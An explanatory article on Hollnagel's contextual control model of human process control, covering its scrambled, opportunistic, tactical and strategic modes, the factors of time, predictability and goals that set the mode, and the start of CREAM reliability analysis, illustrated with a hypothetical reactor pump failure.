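# Contextual control modes, from scrambled to strategic, and what determines them

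## The contextual control model of 1993 and its four modes

The contextual control model (COCOM) describes how people in charge of a changing process decide what to do next. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel set it out in 1993 in a book on human reliability analysis, the branch of engineering that estimates how likely people are to make errors at work. He argued that circumstances determine the choice far more than any fixed order of mental steps does. The model has four control modes. In scrambled control, a person acts almost at random. In opportunistic control, they seize on whatever stands out. In tactical control, they follow a known plan, and in strategic control, they look ahead to distant goals. Other researchers have since used the four modes to study teams that balance a gas network and people who repair a disrupted airline schedule.

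### Control and the control room

Control, in this field, means keeping a process close to its desired course, so that unwanted deviations are small or do not occur. A driver who hits another car has, by this standard, lost control. Hollnagel and two co-writers gave a definition of this kind in 1995, and Björn Johansson, Hollnagel and Åsa Granlund build on it in a paper in Johnson's proceedings volume, *21st European Annual Conference on Human Decision Making and Control* (2002). Their paper also cites an older definition, in which control is the use of one process to govern another. For example, a pedestrian who presses the button at a crossing uses the traffic lights to govern the cars.

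*A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, by Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, treats the driver and the car as one unit. It counts the unit as in control if unexpected conditions do not arise, or if the unit can avoid the bad outcomes of those that do. The unit can therefore skid and still be in control if the driver corrects the skid.

The definition also assumes that somebody knows what the desired course is. The designers of a power plant have mostly settled this in advance and built it into alarms, limits and procedures, but nobody has done the same for a forest fire. Johansson and colleagues point out that the aim may at first be to put the fire out, and that a change of wind can change the aim to getting people away safely. In a large Swedish fire they describe, the commanders lost contact with their brigades, and the firefighters carried on with their own local guesses about the situation.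 Some of them were surrounded by flames, though nobody was seriously injured. Experience matters for the same reason. A practised driver hears that something is wrong when a tyre is soft, while a beginner, busy with the pedals and the wheel, does not yet know what a normal car sounds like.

The model developed around control rooms. *Self-reference as a problem in the control of complex systems* reports that a typical power plant has several hundred valves, pumps and tanks. Automatic controllers do most of the moment-to-moment work, while an operator sets targets, watches the readings and steps in when the automation cannot cope. Such an operator is a supervisor, meaning a person responsible for a process that a machine carries out. Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues explain in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* that this job developed as companies first automated parts of the process,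 then gathered controls and displays into one room, then put the information on computer screens, and that the first two changes each left an operator supervising a larger part of the plant.

Researchers disagree about how control room operators spend their time. Designers long assumed "operation by exception", in which the operator leaves the process alone until an alarm sounds. Zwaga and Hoonhout, whom Stanton and colleagues cite, thought this view was flawed and that operators constantly look for information and manage the plant by staying aware of it. Stanton and Ashleigh's study of control rooms in the energy industry found something in between. The operators aimed to plan ahead, but in some situations they reacted to the system instead.

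### Feedback and feedforward

Engineers describe this contrast as one between feedback control, which corrects a process after a deviation has appeared, and feedforward control, which acts before the deviation, based on a prediction. Driving involves both. A driver uses feedback to stay in lane, noticing a small drift and steering against it in less than a second and with hardly any attention. Choosing the destination and arrival time is feedforward. It mostly happens before the journey, takes minutes, and relies on an estimate of how the trip will go. Hollnagel and colleagues describe the driving tasks in between, such as settling on a speed or watching traffic and road signs, as mixtures of the two.

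Nobody can run a complicated process on feedforward alone. Johansson and colleagues derive this from the law of requisite variety, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. Under this law, a regulator must have at least as much variety as the process it regulates. If the process can go wrong in fifty ways that call for fifty different responses, a regulator with forty responses will sometimes fail. Without feedback, the regulator would need perfect knowledge of every disturbance that might occur, which no operator or procedure writer has. People on the spot therefore always have to adjust the procedure or fill in what it leaves out.

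Feedback also has weaknesses. The process may change by itself, so an operator who sees a temperature fall cannot easily tell whether her last action caused it. Johansson and colleagues also cite what Weinberg and Weinberg called the fundamental regulator paradox. The regulator's task is to remove variation, yet variation is its main source of information about how well it is doing. An operator who holds a tank level constant for a month learns very little from the gauge about whether her settings would survive a larger upset. Any competent operator therefore uses both feedback and feedforward, in proportions that vary from one occasion to the next. Hollnagel's modes differ in large part by how far the person can still act ahead of events.

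### The objection to fixed sequences

Procedural models, which describe an operator's thinking as a series of steps, long dominated explanations of this kind of work. Hollnagel's (2000) *Modelando a ordem da ação humana*, a set of Portuguese slides condensing his chapter on the orderliness of human action, presents the typical version as a loop. The operator monitors the process, detects a change in its state, diagnoses it, evaluates the situation and acts, and the result feeds back into the monitoring.

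The best-known relative of this loop is the step-ladder, or decision ladder, of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. One side of the ladder goes up from an alert through observing, identifying the state of the system, interpreting the consequences and evaluating them against the goals. The other side goes down from defining a task, through choosing a procedure, to carrying it out. TU Delft lecture slides show these steps next to the diagram of Hollnagel's model. When a pump stops, an operator who climbs the whole ladder hears the alarm, reads the gauges, concludes that the pump has failed and works out what the failure will do to the plant. The operator then weighs saving the product against sparing the equipment, decides to restore the flow, finds the right procedure and starts the standby pump.

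Hollnagel objects that this order appears only in hindsight. He reduces thinking to four functions: observing, identifying, planning and acting. Before the event, any of them may follow any other. Even a five-step sequence could take 1,024 forms (4⁵), and nothing in the functions determines which one will occur. Afterwards, only one sequence is on record, and it is easy to give a reason for each step. This makes the order seem to come from the person's thinking, though it may come from the explanation.

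Hollnagel also objects to how such models treat the surroundings. They describe the mind as a device that the world affects only through its inputs, and they present one sequence as the natural or proper one. He calls this kind of model a procedural prototype. The alternative, a contextual prototype, assumes that the situation determines the next action and ranks no sequence as more proper or more likely than the others. The abstract of *The Human in Control* extends the argument to work in general: a description of what people should do may be enough where designers can specify a system completely, but most workplaces are underspecified, so people have to vary what they do to fill the gaps.

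Part of this criticism does not apply to Rasmussen. Neelam Naikar and Alyson Saunders, who used the ladder to analyse aircraft accidents in Johnson's volume, chose it over more traditional models because its steps need not be taken in a straight line, a person can enter it at many points, and it allows leaps from one part to another. An experienced operator may go straight from recognising the stopped pump to pressing the start button for the spare. In his own paper on human performance, Rasmussen also described people as goal-oriented creatures who choose their goals and look for the information they need, rather than as machines that turn inputs into outputs.

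A narrower form of the objection still holds. A shortcut is defined by comparison with the full route, so the ladder still contains a standard order, and the ladder alone does not explain why the same operator goes through every step on one day and skips most of them on another. Hollnagel's model tries to explain this variation. But because it ranks no sequence above another, it is less useful for understanding what happens within a single diagnosis.

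### Competence, constructs and the cycle

Hollnagel separates what a person can do, which he calls competence, from how the person chooses among those abilities. Competence has two parts. The activity set contains the actions that the person can carry out and that make sense in the present situation, such as opening a valve, starting a pump or telephoning the maintenance crew. The template set contains the plans, procedures, rules and rules of thumb that can guide those actions. A template may be a printed emergency card or just a habit of checking the valve before the pump.

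Control covers which action a person chooses from the activity set, whether a template guides the choice, and how far ahead the person thinks before choosing. Stanton and colleagues quote Hollnagel's remark that the "essence of control is planning". In his view, an operator builds the sequence of actions as she goes, drawing on her competence and what the situation offers. He attributes regular patterns in people's work to the regularity of the environment as well as to people's aims.

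The remaining component is constructs, Hollnagel's term for what a person knows or assumes about the situation in which the action takes place. Other psychologists speak of mental models, schemas or representations. Constructs may be wrong. An operator who believes the standby pump is ready will act on that belief even if a fitter took the pump apart an hour ago.

These parts form a cycle. An event occurs in the process, which the person's last action may or may not have caused. The person interprets the event, and this interpretation confirms or changes the constructs. The person then uses those constructs and their competence to choose the next action, which alters the process and leads to a new event. The control mode governs how the person chooses the next action and judges its outcome. The mode depends chiefly on how much time the person believes there is, how well outcomes can be predicted,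 and how many goals the situation imposes at once.

The idea of a cycle goes back to the American psychologist Ulric Neisser, who in 1976 described perception as a circle in which people's expectations direct where they look, and what they find changes those expectations. Johansson and colleagues conclude that people can in principle detect only what they know to be possible, and in practice only what they expect. An operator who has never heard of a flow meter sticking will take a steady reading as a sign that all is well. Unlike the ladder, which begins with an alert, a cycle has no natural first step, because the person was already expecting something before the alarm sounded.

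### The four modes

Hollnagel defined each mode in the 1993 book, and *Decision Making During an Airline Rescheduling Task*, by Feigh, Pritchett and colleagues, quotes the definitions with their page numbers. Several of the definitions depend on the event horizon, which is how far back and ahead in time a person looks when choosing an action.

In **scrambled control**, "the choice of next action is completely unpredictable or random". The event horizon has shrunk to the present moment, so the person does not use what happened a minute ago and cannot foresee what an action will bring about. Any action that looks like a response will do, and the person judges the outcome only as success or failure. Stanton and colleagues give the example of a sudden emergency that the operator does not recognise or has no experience of, and describe the behaviour as impulsive or even panicky. They place most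 errors in this mode. An observer would see unconnected actions, some repeated to no purpose and others broken off before they could take effect. "Random" is best taken as a limit that people approach, since even someone in a panic is likelier to press a button within reach than one across the room.

In **opportunistic control** the person picks an action "from the current context alone", going mainly by its most salient features. The person has a reason for each action, but it comes from whatever stands out, such as a flashing light, the loudest alarm, or a resemblance to something that happened last month. Hollnagel describes the choice as resting on association. There is little planning, and the event horizon reaches barely beyond the current reading and the immediate effect of the action. Stanton and colleagues add that operators fall back on habit, and they connect this state with too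 little time or knowledge and with a plant in an abnormal condition. Someone watching could guess each move from the screen, because the operator attends to whatever is most noticeable on it and would miss a problem that produces no alarm.

One variant of the opportunistic mode, for which Stanton and colleagues report the name explorative control, is better regarded. When something unusual happens and no known plan fits, a person may probe the problem and test possible solutions. This still belongs with the opportunistic mode because the person chooses the next action from the situation at hand, without following a plan of any length. It differs in its purpose, which is to learn from the result. To an observer, exploratory action looks like small, reversible moves, each followed by a pause while the person watches for the response.

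Under **tactical control**, "the person's event horizon goes beyond the dominant needs of the present". The person follows a known plan, rule or procedure more or less closely, and looks as far ahead as it extends. Hollnagel adds that the actions considered are still close extrapolations of the current situation. Stanton and colleagues expect fewer errors here than in the scrambled and opportunistic modes, but note that the immediate situation and the displays still strongly influence the operator. An observer who knew the procedure could predict each step and would see the operator check its result before starting the next. Most good routine work is probably done in this mode.

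A person in **strategic control** is "using a wider event horizon and looking ahead at higher level goals". The person chooses actions by prediction, considering beforehand what each action requires, what side effects it may have and how it affects other goals. Afterwards, the person takes account of delayed effects as well as immediate ones. Hollnagel expected this mode to give more efficient and robust performance and called it the ideal to strive for. It is also the hardest mode to recognise from outside. An observer may see an operator ask about tomorrow's deliveries, make a small adjustment whose purpose becomes clear only hours later, or do nothing for a while because waiting is better.

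A single action therefore seldom reveals the mode. An operator could start a standby pump in any of the four modes, and one who follows a printed procedure may be doing so because she has compared it with the alternatives and found that it serves her longer-term aims. Observers need to see a series of actions and preferably hear the talk that goes with them. In *How to assess team performance in terms of control*, Palmqvist, Bergström and Henriqson base a protocol for assessing teams on the model, intending to move attention from good and bad behaviours to what the team is actually doing.

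"Strategic" and "tactical" can mislead because John Michon's 1985 account of driving, which Hollnagel and colleagues discuss, uses them differently. Michon named three levels of task: strategic for planning the trip, tactical for manoeuvring and operational for handling the car. Hollnagel's modes are ways of choosing what to do, so a person can carry out Michon's strategic task of planning a trip in the scrambled mode.

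### One pump failure in four circumstances

A hypothetical plant can help compare the four modes. One operator supervises a reactor cooled by a jacket of cold water. Pump A circulates the water, and pump B is on standby. If the flow stops for long enough, the reactor heats up until an automatic trip shuts it down, and the batch is lost. The operator has a printed card for the loss of pump A and has practised the procedure. At 2:10 p.m., pump A stops.

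Suppose first that the reactor is running at a fraction of its load. The temperature will take over an hour to matter, the rest of the plant is quiet, and a colleague is in the room. The operator starts pump B, but it is overdue for service, and a full-load batch due in the morning will need a reliable spare. She lowers the feed a little so that pump B can run gently, asks the fitters to open up pump A before they leave at four, and warns the planner that the morning batch may have to wait. This is strategic control, because she takes account of the service record and the next day's work, and most of her actions concern deviations that have not happened.

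When the reactor is at its ordinary load and the operator has about twenty minutes, her control is tactical, which is perfectly adequate. She takes out the card and follows its steps in order: she checks that the inlet valve of pump B is open, starts the pump, waits for the reading that confirms the flow, isolates the failed pump A and reports the fault. Then she goes back to her normal round. She doesn't think about the next day's batch, because the card ends with the fault report.

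In another version, the reactor is at full load and has about five minutes. A second unit is also in trouble, and a dozen alarms have come in at once. The temperature alarm is flashing, so she opens the bypass valve, which brought the temperature down in a different incident last month. She then sees a low-flow alarm and starts pump B without checking its inlet valve, which is shut, so the pump runs but moves no water. A new alarm from the second unit draws her away before she notices. Her control is opportunistic because each action makes sense as a response to the signal in front of her, but together they do not form a plan. If the other unit were quiet and the card had simply failed to work, she might take the exploratory route. She would open the bypass by a tenth and watch whether the flow reading moves, to find out whether the pump or the meter is at fault.

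In the last case, the trip is a minute away, half of the screens are blank, and there are so many alarms that the list scrolls faster than the operator can read. Her control is now scrambled. She presses the start button of pump A, which has failed, and presses it again. She opens a valve and closes it before the temperature could have responded. She silences the alarms. Neither she nor a colleague at her shoulder could say what she will do next.

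The operator knew the same things in all four versions. The activity set always included starting pump B, and the template set always included the card, so an investigator would be wrong to blame the lost batch on poor training. The versions differed in how much of her competence entered into the choice. This separation between having competence and using it is the most useful part of the model, and it distinguishes COCOM from explanations that trace a bad decision to a missing skill.

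Hollnagel thought it reasonable to regard control as a continuous dimension, from little or no control to a high degree of it, with the four modes as regions on that scale. An operator who follows the first two steps of the card and then abandons it for a flashing alarm is somewhere between tactical and opportunistic control. People can also move along the scale within a single incident, and laboratory teams that did so mostly moved between neighbouring modes.

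Johansson and colleagues use "control" to describe how close a process stays to its desired course, whereas the modes describe how a person chooses what to do. A person in a higher mode should usually keep the process closer to its course, but there are exceptions. The operator in the last version might hit the start button of pump B by luck and save the batch, and the one in the first might plan with care and lose it to a fault that nobody could have foreseen. Each mode also combines several features, including the event horizon, the basis of the choice and the thoroughness of the check afterwards, and these do not always change together. A tired operator who follows a card to the letter but never looks at the flow reading is tactical in choosing and close to scrambled in judging the result, and the 1993 definitions do not include a rule for placing her on the scale.

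## How time, predictability and the number of goals set the mode

In the pump example, the operator had the same training and printed card every time, and only the circumstances changed. In his 1993 book, Hollnagel attributes movement between the modes to "a combination of situational and person (or internal) conditions" (quoted by Feigh and colleagues). The situational conditions include the minutes left before the reactor trips and the number of alarms on the screen. The personal ones include how many minutes the operator thinks are left and how well she knows the plant. Two operators who face the same failure can therefore end up in different modes.

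### The factors of 1993 and the table of 2005

Hollnagel's diagram of the model, which TU Delft reprints in its lecture slides, names three factors alongside the control mode: "subjectively available time", "number of current goals" and "determination of outcome". Subjectively available time is how much time the person believes they have to act, but the other two terms are less clear than they seem.

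Hollnagel and the American researcher David Woods gave a fuller list in *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations of Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2005), which has chapters on control and cognition and on time and control. Palmqvist and colleagues reprint their table of the four modes, which says in plain words:

| Mode | Number of goals | Time the person feels is available | How the person evaluates the outcome | How the person selects an action |
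|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Plenty | Elaborately | From models and predictions |
| Tactical | Several, within limits | Enough | In detail | From plans or experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, in competition | Barely enough | Concretely | By habit or association |
| Scrambled | One, perhaps unrelated to the task | Too little | Crudely | At random |

The "one goal" in the bottom row could be stopping the noise of an alarm, which does not affect the reactor. "Concretely" probably means the person checks only the immediate, visible effect, such as whether a light has gone out.

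Palmqvist and colleagues also distinguish the modes by other features, including how much information people look for, whether they compare alternatives, whether they follow rules and how many plans they have. They point out that Hollnagel and Woods did not present any mode as preferable in itself and treated the level of control as specific to the context. This view differs from Hollnagel's 1993 remark that strategic control is the ideal to strive for. It is also easier to defend, because an operator with three minutes left who starts to think about tomorrow's production will probably lose today's batch.

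Available time is a main parameter in the 2005 account, and Palmqvist and colleagues show how each of the others depends on it. Someone short of time looks for less information and may take the first acceptable option. She may not be able to assess the situation well enough to know which procedure applies. An alarm can pull her away from her task, whereas with more time she could first consider what caused it.

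### The time available and the time needed

Hollnagel singled out two durations, the time a person needs to evaluate what has happened and the time needed to select a response, and compared them with the time available. Carrying out the response takes time as well. If E is the time to evaluate, S the time to select, P the time to perform the action and A the time available, a person can keep control as long as

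E + S + P < A.

All four quantities depend on the workplace. Feigh and colleagues describe airline managers who must ask the maintenance department how long a repair will take and search awkward text screens that hold data on hundreds of flights. Both tasks lengthen E, and a better display would shorten it. S is shorter when a printed card names the next step than when the person has to compare several options. P may be a second for an operator who clicks a button and ten minutes for one who has to send a colleague across the site to turn a valve.

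In the reactor example, with pump A stopped and no other trouble, the operator has 180 seconds before the trip. The operator needs 60 seconds to evaluate the situation, 30 to choose an action and 20 to carry it out. The total is 110 seconds, so the condition holds with 70 seconds to spare.

Suppose her first action, opening the bypass valve, fails and the temperature keeps rising. She has 70 seconds left and a full cycle still takes 110, so she skips the evaluation and only chooses and acts, which takes 50. Without having worked out why the bypass failed, she will probably go by whatever is most prominent on the screen. If this action fails too, she has 20 seconds left, which is enough time to press something but not to choose what. She will then have gone from tactical to opportunistic to scrambled control in under three minutes, although nothing about the plant or her training has changed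 since the pump stopped.

In the example, she learns at once whether an action has worked. If the temperature reading takes another 30 seconds to respond, her first attempt takes 140 seconds and leaves 40. Choosing and acting takes 50, so she drops straight to the last stage. A wrong first action therefore does more harm in a slow process, even though slow processes may look more forgiving.

A right action has the opposite effect, even if it solves only part of the problem. Suppose she lowers the feed at the first attempt and the reactor heats up half as fast. The 70 seconds that remain become 140, which is again enough for a full cycle, so she can find out what is wrong with the pump. The paper by Johansson, Hollnagel and Granlund in Johnson's volume includes a table, taken from earlier work by Hollnagel, that lists slowing the rate of change among the ways to limit the damage while an accident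 is under way. An airline crew that enters a holding pattern before working through a fault gains time in a similar way.

A wrong action may also speed the process up. If the operator had raised the feed by mistake, she would have lost the 110 seconds and had less than 70 seconds left. Running short of time can make a person lose control, which then leaves even less time, so a small slip early in an incident can matter more than a large one later.

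Skipping the evaluation seems reasonable when a person knows the situation well enough to guess and a wrong guess has minor consequences. In an invented example, an action chosen after a full evaluation works eight times in ten, a quick choice works five times in ten, and failed attempts do no harm and do not affect one another. One full attempt followed by a quick one takes 160 seconds and succeeds 90% of the time, while three quick attempts take 150 seconds and succeed about 88% of the time. If the quick choice works only three times in ten, the success rates fall to 86% and 66%, and the evaluation is clearly worth the 60 seconds it takes.

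People who cannot meet the condition can restore it in several ways. Feigh and colleagues list some that earlier researchers had found, such as trading accuracy for speed, dropping tasks and switching to a simpler strategy. Some people instead work harder and keep up their performance, at least for a while. An airline manager who might consider many ways to keep delays small on a quiet day may switch to a simpler strategy on a busy day with serious disruption and run the entire fleet an hour late. This wastes some time for almost everyone, but it may well be the best decision the manager has time to make.

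### Why felt time matters more than clock time

The operator isn't told that she has 180 seconds, so she estimates the time from the temperature, how fast it is rising and her memory of earlier incidents. The actual time available determines whether she acts soon enough, but she can only base her choice on her estimate, so the estimate determines her control mode.

The estimate can be wrong in either direction. If she believes she has 100 seconds, a full cycle of 110 seems impossible, so she skips the evaluation and works opportunistically, leaving more than a minute unused. If she believes she has 300 seconds, she may check every reading twice and weigh more options. Evaluating then takes 120 seconds and choosing takes 60, and the reactor trips as she reaches for the button. Feigh and colleagues likewise warn that a person who misjudges the available time may use a mode that does not give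 the best performance possible in that time, including by trying for a higher mode than the situation allows. Researchers who vary time limits in experiments will miss both errors if they look only at clock time.

An alarm the operator doesn't understand can make three minutes feel like one, because she cannot tell how fast the trouble is developing. Palmqvist and colleagues link lack of time to unexpected events, which interrupt what people are doing and upset their plans. Practice probably eases the time pressure, since an operator who has seen the temperature climb before knows roughly how long it takes.

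The estimate also changes as the incident goes on. *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, 2026) applies the model's cycle to an airliner, where outside events and feedback keep changing the crew's understanding of the situation. Their sense of how much time they have is part of that understanding, so each turn of the cycle revises it. A failed action takes time and also shows the operator that she misread the state of the plant. She may reasonably conclude that she has less time than she thought, and cut her next evaluation shorter than necessary.

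### Predictability of outcome

"Predictability of outcome" is best understood as how well a person can tell beforehand what an action or event will lead to, an idea spread across several parts of the model. Neither the 1993 diagram nor the 2005 table contains the word "predictability". The nearest phrase in the diagram, "determination of outcome", could mean either knowing beforehand what an action will lead to or finding out afterwards what it did. The 2005 column on evaluating the outcome clearly concerns what has already happened, and prediction appears in that table only in the strategic row, as a basis for selecting actions. Palmqvist and colleagues discuss "prediction of future events" as a separate parameter and say that it determines the choice of action.

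The forward-looking and backward-looking meanings are connected, because someone who cannot predict an outcome can evaluate it only crudely, for example by noting that the reactor has not tripped yet. The operator who starts pump B and expects the flow to return within ten seconds can tell that something is wrong if it does not. Without that expectation, she would learn almost nothing from a flat reading, because she would not know whether to wait longer.

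Ashby's law of requisite variety explains why prediction is hard. Suppose that a process is subject to D different disturbances, that the regulator has R different responses, and that the same response to two different disturbances never gives the same result. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of different results below D divided by R. With 50 disturbances and 10 responses, there will be at least five different results, whatever the regulator chooses. If only one of them is acceptable, some disturbances will always lead to an unacceptable result.

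Lack of time makes this worse by reducing the number of responses the operator can use. She may know 40 ways to deal with trouble in the cooling system, but if she has 20 seconds left, she can use only those she can reach and carry out in that time, perhaps two or three. Time and predictability are not fully separate factors, because a shortage of time cuts R and a surprise lengthens E.

Engineers can also satisfy the law by reducing D. Johansson and colleagues distinguish constructed systems, such as a power plant, from natural ones, such as a forest fire. The designers of a constructed system put sensors where they expect trouble, and self-regulation often keeps the process steady. An operator can predict such a process because its designers have already removed much of its variety. But Johansson and colleagues note that very unlikely events may be hard to monitor because the interface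 makes no provision for them. They also think constructed systems are often more vulnerable to disruption than natural ones, whose parts are more loosely connected.

People who control a natural system have to work out for themselves what to measure and how to intervene. They badly need predictions, but feedback is harder to get and often incomplete or of lower quality. They also have little time to get to know the process, so they depend on what they knew before it began. A fire brigade may therefore know quite well what to do at an ordinary flat fire, but will be much less certain at a fire in surroundings it rarely sees.

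The Swedish forest fire, in which commanders lost contact with their brigades, shows several of these problems at once. The fire spread very fast, and the commanders and firefighters had no stated agreement on how to coordinate. Professional firefighters and volunteers misunderstood each other, partly because the instructions were unclear and partly because the volunteers did not understand forest firefighting. The volunteers came from the national guard, sports clubs and the local area, and their numbers varied. The commanders were unsure what resources they had, who had the right to allocate them and how competent the people were. They therefore had to control an unpredictable organisation as well as an unpredictable fire. Johansson and colleagues describe judging the state of that organisation as a great burden for the commanders.

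The case supports the claim that poor predictability weakens control, but it does not show that predictability was the cause, because the fire was also fast and the commanders had lost their communications. Any of these could have led the firefighters to act on local guesses. The evidence is an account of a single event, so nobody could vary one factor while holding the others constant.

A second case in the same paper suggests that people can make a process more predictable by talking about it. A telephone company ran a radio network for mobile phones. Engineers understand the radio theory well, but the network's behaviour depends on so many natural factors that it is hard to predict or control. The teams responsible for construction, faults, tuning, planning and hardware constantly exchanged information, and so built up a shared history of how the network had behaved and what corrections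 they had tried. The researchers found that this made tuning and alarm handling more efficient, and they considered it necessary for running the network at all. The teams became better at predicting the effects of the radio waves, although the waves themselves had not changed. Predictability therefore depends on the people dealing with a process as well as on the process itself, so one shift may find a plant predictable when another does not.

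Johansson and colleagues say that much design work tries to provide more feedback, faster. They would prefer tools that help people state and share their goals, since these determine which feedback is important. The timing condition also supports their view. Every extra reading takes time to interpret, so more feedback can lengthen the evaluation and push a busy operator into a lower mode.

They also object when investigators blame operators for decisions that made a disaster worse. Investigators know afterwards how the fire moved or which valve was shut. To judge which control mode was open to the operators, they have to ask what the operators could have foreseen with the information available at the time.

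### Goals the situation imposes and goals the person attends to

People who have too much to look after usually do worse. In a list of working conditions published in 1998, Hollnagel likewise wrote that having more simultaneous goals than a person can manage makes performance less reliable. The goals column in the 2005 table seems to contradict this, because it pairs strategic control with several goals and scrambled control with one, which might suggest that adding goals improves control.

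The contradiction disappears once two meanings of "number of goals" are separated. It can mean the number of goals the situation requires a person to pursue at that moment, or the number the person attends to when choosing the next action. The 1998 list uses the first meaning. The 2005 table must use the second, because a goal that is "not necessarily task relevant" cannot be one the task requires. The 1993 phrase, "number of current goals", fits either.

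As the imposed goals increase, the attended goals may rise for a while and then fall. Suppose the operator with 180 seconds also gets an alarm on the second unit and an urgent call from the planner. A full cycle for each of the three problems would take 330 seconds in total. She could deal with the pump properly and ignore the rest, attending to one of the three imposed goals, or she could skip the evaluations and give each problem 50 seconds, 150 in total. If she is still further behind, she may attend only to a goal that is easy to reach but irrelevant, like silencing the alarm. Palmqvist and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which people who have very little time can work only for one basic goal, such as staying physically unharmed, and add more as the pressure eases.

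The example also shows that the table describes only typical cases. If the operator attends only to the pump and follows the card, she is in tactical control with one goal, although the table gives that mode several. If she makes hasty attempts at three goals, she is in opportunistic control. An observer therefore can't reliably infer the mode from the number of goals alone.

Someone in strategic control can handle several goals partly because she addresses them together. In the version with more than an hour to spare, the operator lowered the feed a little, which kept the reactor cool, protected pump B and preserved a spare for the next morning. One evaluation and one action served all three goals, so they did not need three cycles. Finding such an action takes time because she has to consider how the goals affect each other. When time is short, she loses the chance to combine them, and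 each new goal needs its own cycle.

Conflict between goals may matter as much as their number. The table lists one or two *competing* goals for opportunistic control. An operator who can either save the product or spare the equipment has only two goals, but any action that serves one harms the other. Five compatible goals may well be easier to handle than these two.

Counting goals is also harder than it sounds. Woltjer and colleagues use a later model by Hollnagel, in which control happens in four layers at once. In a cockpit, the crew may be heading for a destination, monitoring the flight path, reducing speed for what lies ahead and making small adjustments to the speed. The goals set at the top layer provide the targets for those below. An observer could count four goals, or one goal with three parts. Two researchers watching the same crew can therefore record different numbers of goals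 unless they agree beforehand how to count them.

### Causes of a mode and signs of it

The table puts possible causes of a mode in the same row as signs by which an observer recognises it. Selecting actions at random defines scrambled control, so it cannot also explain why somebody is in that mode. The same goes for crude evaluation of outcomes. The number of goals a person attends to is at best a sign, since people drop goals when they lose control.

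In the worst case, an investigator watches a recording of the pump failure, sees the operator press a dead start button twice, and classifies her control as scrambled. He then explains the scrambled control by saying that she must have felt she had no time. If the button presses are his only evidence for that feeling, his explanation is circular and no observation could prove it wrong.

Sorting the table's columns can answer part of the objection. Felt time and the goals the situation imposes come before the choice, while the way people select actions, judge outcomes and limit their attention comes with the choice or after it. On this reading, the table describes both the circumstances and the behaviour of each mode, but the causal claim concerns only the circumstances. A programmer who wants to simulate an operator has to make this separation anyway, by deciding which quantities determine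 the control mode and which result from it. TU Delft's slides show one such simulation, published in 1998 by Bye, Hollnagel and others, in which the control mode has its own module, separate from those that evaluate events and select actions.

Researchers can also set the circumstances themselves. Feigh and colleagues fixed the time limits of their rescheduling tasks in advance, without regard to the mode people would use, and then asked participants to rate their mode. The participants' behaviour could not have caused the time limits, so a link between the limits and the rated modes is a finding that could have turned out otherwise. This answers the charge of circularity for clock time, but less fully for felt time, which the model treats as the real cause and which experimenters cannot set directly.

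Another reply to the charge of circularity is that, in a loop, the same quantity can be an effect at one moment and a cause at another. An operator's hasty first action leaves her with less time, which makes her second action hastier. This explanation is not circular if the observer records when each thing happened. Researchers can tell which came first by rating the mode over successive intervals and measuring time pressure separately, but not from a single rating that covers both for a whole session.

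The table does not say how much time is "adequate", and if the word means "enough for tactical control", the explanation becomes circular again. The timing condition helps because it allows the terms to be defined through E, S and P. Time is adequate when a full cycle fits, just adequate when only choosing and acting fit, and inadequate when even those do not. By this standard the operator's 180 seconds were adequate, her 70 were just adequate and her last 20 were inadequate, and one can tell this without looking at how she behaved. Hollnagel and Woods did not define the words this way in their table, so this is a proposal for using it. A person in a lower mode spends less time evaluating, so E depends on the mode. Researchers would therefore have to measure the three durations beforehand, with practised operators under no pressure, and use those values for everyone.

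Felt time is the hardest to measure. Palmqvist and colleagues divide the parameters into observable ones, such as how people look for information and whether they follow a procedure, and hidden ones, such as felt time and the number of goals. They measured the hidden ones with a questionnaire that the teams filled in after each exercise. By then people know how things turned out, and a team that did badly may remember having had less time than it believed it had during the exercise. Asking people while they work would avoid this, but answering each question takes a few seconds and so reduces the time being measured.

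## Error probabilities assigned to the modes in 1998

Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely people are to fail, so that a plant's risk assessment can include human failures alongside those of pumps and valves. In his 1998 book *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, Hollnagel gave each of the four control modes a range of failure probabilities for use in this analysis. An analyst who knows the working conditions can find the likely mode and then its range.

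### Dougherty's argument about context

Human reliability analysis began in the 1960s. Simon French of Manchester Business School notes that analysts at first treated a person like any other component of the system. By the early 1990s, nuclear risk assessments mostly used two kinds of method. One divides a task into small steps and estimates the chance of failure at each. The other estimates the chance of failure from the time available, using a curve of how long crews usually take to respond.

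Dougherty (1993), in *Context and human reliability analysis*, argued that neither dividing tasks into steps nor using time curves could deal with the circumstances in which people act. An analyst who divides a task has no rule for when to stop, and the steps on paper may have little to do with how reliably a crew performs them. The time curves involve hardly any analysis of the work. They also handle anticipation poorly, because a curve that starts when an alarm sounds doesn't account for a trained crew that may have been expecting it for some time.

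Dougherty's example was an incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators did not carry out a drastic procedure that no plant had ever used, because they were working on another plan they believed would make it unnecessary. Their plan worked, and the company later changed the procedure to match what they had done. An analyst who checked their actions against the written steps would have recorded a failure. Dougherty concluded that "context is everything". He welcomed Hollnagel's contextual approach but pointed out that it had no method for producing probabilities, which risk assessments require.

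### From nine conditions to a mode

CREAM supplied such a method in two versions, a basic one for screening and an extended one for closer study. In the basic version, the analyst rates nine "common performance conditions", and each rating counts as improving reliability, reducing it or making no significant difference.

Suppose the operator of the cooled reactor is on the night shift when pump A stops. The reactor is at full load and the second unit is also in trouble. She has the printed card but only a few months' experience, and the on-call fitter does not answer. The table gives the levels for each condition from *Sensitivity analysis of the CREAM method for Human Reliability* (Bedford and Bayley, 2008), with her ratings in the last column.

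| Condition | Improves reliability | No significant effect | Reduces reliability | Night-shift operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Very efficient | Efficient | Inefficient or deficient | Efficient: no effect |
| Working conditions | Advantageous | Compatible | Incompatible | Compatible: no effect |
| Displays, controls and support | Supportive | Adequate or tolerable | Inappropriate | Adequate: no effect |
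| Procedures and plans | Appropriate | Acceptable | Inappropriate | Appropriate: improves |
| Number of simultaneous goals | (none) | Within capacity | More than capacity | More than capacity: reduces |
| Available time | Adequate | Temporarily inadequate | Continuously inadequate | Continuously inadequate: reduces |
| Time of day | (none) | Day | Night | Night: reduces |
| Training and experience | Adequate, with high experience | Adequate, with limited experience | Inadequate | Limited experience: no effect |
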